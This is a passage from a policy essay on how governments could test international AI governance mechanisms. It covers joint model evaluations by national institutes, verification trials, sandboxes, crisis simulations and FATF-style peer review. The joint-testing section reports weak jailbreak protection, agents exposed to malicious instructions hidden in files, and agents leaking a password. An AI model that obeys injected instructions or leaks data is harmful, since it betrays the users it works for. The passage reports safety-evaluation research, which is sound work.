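Real rankings have a similar problem. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* grades countries' disclosure arrangements from S, the highest, down to C. A country with a disclosure law but no companies yet disclosing anything would get a C. So would a country where companies disclose a great deal under official guidance but no law requires it, even though the two countries need opposite remedies.

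A table for negotiators should therefore keep the criteria separate and describe the trade-offs in words, for example that the verified limit might reduce risk the most but would expose more secrets than incident reporting and has less evidence behind it. Each government could then add its own weights in a separate column, so others can see whether they disagree with it about facts or priorities.

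Governments also don't have to pick only one proposal. In the invented scores, mutual recognition never ranks first on its own, whatever the weights, but a government could adopt it together with incident reporting. The reports would show which dangers the tests had missed, and after a run of serious incidents, governments might reconsider a limit on training that they had rejected.

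## How to find out whether a mechanism works

Before choosing a mechanism, governments need only the research that could change their choice, even if other gaps in the comparison of mechanisms remain. Five methods could supply it: joint tests by several governments, trials of verification techniques, linked regulatory sandboxes, crisis simulations, and before-and-after studies of new laws.

### What a study is worth

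Suppose a government is choosing between two schemes. Option A, perhaps a modest incident-reporting system, is certain to yield a benefit of 6. Option B, perhaps mutual recognition of model tests, yields 12 if it works and nothing if it fails. The government thinks B has a 0.4 chance of working. B is therefore worth 0.4 × 12 = 4.8 on average, so the government chooses A.

Now suppose a study could reveal beforehand whether B works. The government would choose B after a good result and A after a bad one, so it could expect:

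0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 6 = 8.4

Without the study it would get 6, so the study is worth up to 2.4.

Real studies make mistakes. In the next table, accuracy is the chance that the study gives the right answer, whether or not B works.

| Accuracy | Chance that B works, after a good result | Expected benefit | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 8.4 | 2.4 |
| 80% | 73% | 7.2 | 1.2 |
| 60% | 50% | 6 | 0 |

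At 60% accuracy, even a good result only makes B as attractive as A, so the government has no reason to change its choice and the study has no value for that choice. A perfect study would also have no value if B could never yield more than 5. If waiting for the results lowers the payoff by 1, the value of the 80%-accurate study falls from 1.2 to 0.2.

A study's usefulness to a government depends on how accurate the government believes it is. If officials in Beijing considered an American study only 60% reliable, it would not help them decide, however reliable it actually was.

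According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), France's evaluation institute similarly advises testers short of time and money to begin by asking what decision the work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step.

### Joint tests by national institutes

National institutes already test AI models together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). In July 2026 its ten members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The group began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It changed its name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share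 best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

The members have published three joint exercises:

| Reported | Teams | Models | Languages | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | 14, in one of three tests | School maths, reading comprehension, multilingual questions |
| June 2025 | Nine members, without the US | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | 10 | Handling harmful requests, for example about crime or private data |
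| July 2025 | The same nine | Four unnamed models: two for fraud and data leaks, two for hacking | 9 for fraud and data leaks | Fraud, data leaks, hacking |

The three teams in the first exercise gave the same model the same maths test and got different scores. Singapore got 89.9%, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. The teams then shared their code and read the model's answers together (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). They traced the gap to limits on the length of answers and the way their software extracted the final number. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. If a law had set the pass mark at 92%, the model would have passed in Britain and the United States but failed in Singapore because of a software problem.

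Debugging could not remove the gap on the reading test, where the scores were 73.3% for Britain, 77.5% for Singapore and 82.7% for the United States. The American team had spent more time on its instructions to the model and asked it to reason step by step. Which score is right depends on what a regulator wants to know. Simple instructions might be better for learning how a model serves ordinary users, but a regulator who fears a skilled attacker needs to know the best the model can do.

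In the second exercise, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human graders found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, though on privacy they did worse in English. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest of the five areas tested.

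In the third exercise, the institutes gave AI agents simulated tools and tasks with a hidden risk. For example, an agent might have to post a file of tweets, one of which contained a password. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports pass rates of 33% to 57% for the larger agent and 14% to 35% for the smaller one, depending on the language.

Those figures reflect incompetence as well as danger. An agent could fail some of the harmless tasks because it could not use the tools. Incompetence could also lead a regulator who saw only the pass rate to mistake a weak model for a safe one. The Canadian team found that agents working for an innocent user resisted malicious instructions hidden in files better in Farsi than in English, apparently because they were worse at following instructions in Farsi. The team expects the agents to become less safe in Farsi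 as they become more capable.

Each agent attempted 156 tasks once in each language. For a pass rate near 50%, the margin of error from chance alone is about 8 percentage points either way, so small differences between languages mean little.

### Disagreements over how to test and grade

Reading thousands of answers takes people a long time, so the institutes also used AI models as judges. In the second exercise, the AI judge disagreed with human graders on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. With agents, disagreement ranged from 15% to 41%, depending on the judge and the language.

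The AI judges were usually more lenient. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of somebody else's hair, and the model gave practical advice along with a warning. The AI judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human grader rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the test.

Human graders disagreed too. Some thought an agent could send a patient's details to a doctor, while others thought it should remove the name first. Some graders forced every case into "pass" or "fail", while others more often marked cases as impossible to judge.

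The French team objected that the AI judge was told to work out whether the user was malicious, although the testers already knew. The team wrote a version of the instructions that replaced this question with one about whether the tools had failed. It also argued that a single pass rate is very hard to interpret when it combines results for malicious and innocent requests.

Some disagreements came from differences between countries' laws. The Canadian graders found that some copyright prompts no longer tested misuse, because T. S. Eliot's works had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. The institutes would have to agree whose law applies or write separate questions for each country, because more training for graders would not settle such a case.

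In the hacking tests, Britain, the EU and Australia ran each task ten times. On about half of one set of 79 tasks, the two models succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. If a model solves a task three times in ten, a tester who tries once has a 70% chance of reporting that it lacks the skill, while ten attempts would reveal the skill at least once about 97% of the time. Faults in the test environment also appeared in 13% to 40% of the tasks that the models failed, so some scores may have been too low.

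The institutes have begun to act on these lessons. In June 2026, Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) published a joint test of how agents leak data in routine use, run partly to study inconsistent grading. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its members' first common guide, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), which has a section on debugging an evaluation.

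The exercises leave out the experiment most relevant to mutual recognition, in which several institutes would separately test the same model against a pass mark agreed beforehand and compare results only at the end. Singapore ran most of the tests on harmful requests, fraud and data leaks itself and sent the results to the other institutes for grading. This shows how far graders agree about the same answers, but gives much less evidence of whether separate institutes would reach the same verdict on a model.

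Even if ten institutes agreed perfectly on a model's test score, that would not show whether compulsory testing prevents accidents, because the score might be a poor predictor of how the model behaves in real use.

### Trials of verification

Governments could hold a contest to measure how well inspectors find secret data centres. One team would hide AI chips at 20 small sites in a willing country, and a team of inspectors would look for them. The inspectors could use the methods in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, such as monitoring power use and making challenge inspections, which are visits to suspicious sites that a country has not declared.

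If the inspectors found 12 of the 20 sites, their estimated success rate would be 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. Even if they found all 20, they might still miss up to about 14% of sites in the long run. The organisers would also have to count false alarms, because inspectors could find every site by accusing every warehouse.

A contest would probably make inspectors look more effective than they are, because a government that was really cheating could prepare for years and threaten anyone who talked. A poor result would therefore be strong evidence against a method, while a good result would be weaker evidence for it.

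A different trial could test monitoring inside a declared data centre. Inspectors first need to know whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one. The operator could run 100 jobs, disguise some of the training jobs as runs of an existing model, and ask the inspectors to label each job.

The operator could also measure how much the inspectors learned. After the visit, the inspectors would write down everything they had worked out about the model, and the operator would compare their notes with the truth. If they labelled 95 jobs correctly and learned nothing useful to a competitor, China's objection to inspections would be much weaker. If they learned the model's design, engineers would know what to fix.

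Britain and Norway held a similar rehearsal for nuclear inspections in 2009, when they practised checking the dismantling of a warhead, using a harmless substitute. Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played the nuclear power, and Britain played the inspecting country. They also built an instrument that gave inspectors a yes-or-no answer about the radioactive material without showing them the measurements. A country with no frontier developer could similarly host an AI trial, with less risk of exposing real secrets.

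### Linked sandboxes

Regulators from different countries could run experiments in linked sandboxes, where they supervise the same trial of a product. At the UN Dialogue, Amandeep Singh Gill suggested using linked sandboxes to run cross-border pilots, evaluate models and share evidence, according to the United Nations transcript. Costa Rica's minister said that a health system or a judicial tool, for example, cannot responsibly move between countries whose documents, audit results or definitions of risk are incompatible.

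Two regulators could each read the same file on a hospital's AI system and decide separately whether it contained enough evidence. They would then compare decisions and list the extra evidence each had wanted. If the file had 30 documents and both regulators accepted the same 24, they could let companies reuse those and focus their own work on the other six.

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot offers some practical experience, though it was not a regulatory sandbox. *Singapore's global AI testing pilot shifts from models to real-world uses* (Damazo-Santos, 2025) reports that the pilot paired 16 specialist testers with 17 organisations that used generative AI in ten industries. The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* explains that the applications had to be in use or being prepared for use. A sandbox with the same rule would show regulators problems that do not appear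 in a demonstration.

Sandboxes often miss rare dangers. If a system causes serious harm once in 10,000 uses, there is about a 90% chance that none will occur in a trial of 1,000 uses. Companies that volunteer for supervision are probably also more careful than average. Sandboxes would therefore help most with paperwork and ordinary faults.

### Crisis simulations

A simulation would be a good way to test the new incident channel between the United States and China. American and Chinese officials could sit in separate rooms and receive news of an invented incident hour by hour. For example, they might first learn that an American company's AI agent has entered a Chinese hospital database, and an hour later that there are signs in the logs that patient records have left the country. Observers would record when each side made its first call, whether both called the event an incident, and whether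 the officials who received the warning believed it.

The organisers could turn this into an experiment by randomly assigning ten pairs of teams to use a list of reportable events and ten to use a vague definition. If nine of the pairs with a list made contact within two hours, but only four of the others did, both governments would have a reason to write a list. With so few pairs, chance could still explain part of the difference.

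Players in a crisis simulation know that nobody will die and that they will not lose their jobs, so they may share information more freely than they would in a real crisis. A government also cannot use a simulation to estimate how likely the crisis is. Simulations are better for finding practical problems, such as a missing translator or a law that bars a company from releasing its logs.

An exercise can expose a fault that nobody then fixes. In 2019 the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise about an invented influenza pandemic. It exposed confusion over which federal agency was in charge, and similar confusion followed when Covid-19 arrived a few months later. The organisers of an AI simulation should therefore name someone to correct each fault, then repeat the exercise.

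### Before and after a new law

Researchers can study a real law by comparing a country that adopts it with a similar country that does not. Suppose one country makes companies report AI incidents:

| | Reports in the year before | Reports in the year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with the law | 20 | 50 | +30 |
| Country without it | 20 | 35 | +15 |

Reports rose by 15 even without the law, perhaps because people used more AI. The law therefore seems to have added the other 15.

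Reports may have risen in the country with the law because companies reported a larger share of incidents, not because AI became more dangerous. For example, if companies reported 20 of 100 incidents in the first year and 50 of 80 in the second, reports would have more than doubled while incidents fell by a fifth. To check whether incidents rose or fell, researchers could count harms that people would notice without company reports, such as deaths and long power cuts, or inspect a sample of companies' internal logs.

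Several laws offer a chance to compare companies' behaviour before and after a rule takes effect, but somebody has to record the "before". New York's 72-hour reporting rule begins in January 2027. South Korea's AI Basic Act is useful because its duties began a year or more before most of its fines. If companies changed their behaviour in 2026, fear of fines is unlikely to be the main reason. If they change it only when fines begin, enforcement probably matters more than the law's text. Companies' published answers under the Hiroshima reporting system could provide part of the baseline.

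Such comparisons are difficult for frontier AI because few companies build the models, and they sell them everywhere. A developer that improves its safety procedures for New York will probably use the same procedures in Texas, so Texas no longer shows what would have happened without the law. The models also change a great deal within a year. Researchers will probably learn more from these studies about how companies comply than about how many disasters a law prevents.

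### How the Financial Action Task Force grades countries

Money launderers hide what they do, so governments cannot easily see whether their laws against it work. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the international body that sets the standards, therefore gives each country two sets of grades, one for its written rules and one for their practical effect.

FATF's *Mutual Evaluations* describes the procedure, which takes up to 18 months:

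1. FATF trains experts from many countries and picks a team. The country under review has no say in the choice.
2. The team spends about four months checking the country's laws against FATF's 40 Recommendations.
3. It visits the country and asks for evidence of results in eleven areas. The country has to prove that its system works.
4. The country can comment on the draft and meet the team, but the team decides the text and the grades it proposes.
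5. The members discuss the report. They can change a grade only by consensus, and the country under review has no vote.
6. The country has to correct its faults. If it makes too little progress, FATF can issue a public warning.

FATF grades a country's written rules from "compliant" (no shortcomings) to "non-compliant" (major shortcomings), as FinIntegrity explains. It grades effectiveness on four levels, from high to low. Anyone can look up a country's results in FATF's *Consolidated assessment ratings*.

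The two sets of grades often differ. By April 2022, 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Report on the state of effectiveness and compliance with the FATF standards* (2022). Many still had trouble investigating large cross-border cases and stopping criminals from using anonymous companies. According to the *FATF effectiveness report summary* by Napier AI, a software vendor, 97% of countries have low or moderate effectiveness at preventing money laundering.

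The American Bar Foundation's *Global Surveillance of Dirty Money* (2014) studied the reviews that began under FATF's 2003 standards and found the objectives too imprecise for reliable evaluation. FATF has since made effectiveness the main part of its reviews, but *Anti-money laundering effectiveness* argues that the new method still labels activities and outputs as outcomes. For example, a country might get credit for prosecuting more launderers even if criminals laundered as much money as before.

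A more basic objection is that nobody has a credible estimate of how much money criminals launder, so nobody can show that the total has fallen. *Can the AML system be evaluated without better data?* makes this point and finds that reviewers have rarely analysed their data seriously. FATF is still adjusting the method. Its latest reviews, including those of Austria, Italy and Singapore, put more weight on results (FATF (2026), *Outcomes FATF Plenary, 11-13 February 2026*), and countries now receive a list of actions with deadlines.

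Unlike the World Internet Conference's single grade for disclosure, two grades would make clear which remedy each country needs, as in this invented comparison:

| Country | Written rule on outside testing | Practical effect | Most urgent remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Compliant: the law requires it | Low: testers cannot get access to the models | Give testers access |
| Q | Non-compliant: there is no law | Substantial: developers admit testers and fix what they find | Put the practice into law |

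The critics' warnings apply to AI as well. Counting tests would measure only activity, so reviewers should check how often a test changed a model or delayed a release. Governments also have not agreed on an AI counterpart to the 40 Recommendations. A few of them could still review each other's incident reporting now, because each could start from its own law. They would have to work faster than FATF, since developers may release several new models in 18 months.

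### A ranked research list

The ranking below favours inexpensive studies that could change a decision governments face soon. It is a judgement, and a government that considers superintelligence the main danger would have good reason to put the verification trials first.

| Rank | Research | Decision it would inform | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simulations of the incident channel | Which events the United States and China report to each other, and how fast | Officials from both, with a third country as host |
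| 2 | Before-and-after studies of reporting laws | Whether to make incident reports compulsory | Universities in several countries, with access to regulators' files |
| 3 | Separate tests of the same model | Whether to accept a foreign test result | NAAIMES members and a Chinese laboratory |
| 4 | Tests in languages that developers neglect | Whether to approve an imported model | Institutes and universities where people speak those languages |
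| 5 | Trials of monitoring in data centres | Whether to admit inspectors | American and Chinese engineers in a third country |
| 6 | Contests to find hidden chips | Whether to negotiate a limit on training | Several governments in a willing host country |
| 7 | Peer reviews with two grades | Whose system to copy or trust | Governments that volunteer |
| 8 | Linked sandboxes | Whether to reuse foreign evidence about ordinary AI products | Pairs of regulators |

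The simulations come first because the channel already exists and the exercise would take only days. The studies of reporting laws are urgent because once New York's rule takes effect, researchers will find it much harder to reconstruct the year before. The contests to find hidden chips could matter a great deal, but no government is close to signing a limit on training. Their value would rise quickly after a serious accident, when leaders might have to decide on one before anyone could organise a trial.

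### Who could do the work credibly

NAAIMES has the most experience of joint testing, but Kenya is its only African member, and China would have little reason to accept the results of tests it took no part in. The American centre wrote in February 2026 that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network (NIST, 2026). That is normal for a government agency, but it gives a rival a reason to check the network's results.

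The UN Panel, which includes American and Chinese scientists, could review a study's design and publish an assessment of the results, though its mandate rules this out for trials at military sites.

Rivals that can repeat each other's tests do not need to trust each other's laboratories. American and Chinese teams could agree on the question, the method and the result that would count as success, then run the test separately on the same open model and publish their code. Canada's institute argues for this kind of openness, except for details that would help someone build a weapon or get around a model's safeguards. Singapore would be a plausible host, since it has led two of the joint exercises and has working relations with both governments.

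Poorer countries need a part in designing the studies as well as access to the results. In the agent exercise, Kenya contributed ten fraud tasks, some of which mentioned M-Pesa, a mobile payment service that many Kenyans use. The team that prepared the Hindi version replaced M-Pesa with an Indian service. Testers in San Francisco or London might not have thought of either service. Several governments could jointly fund such work, without money from AI developers, and let the countries that import the models choose some of the questions.
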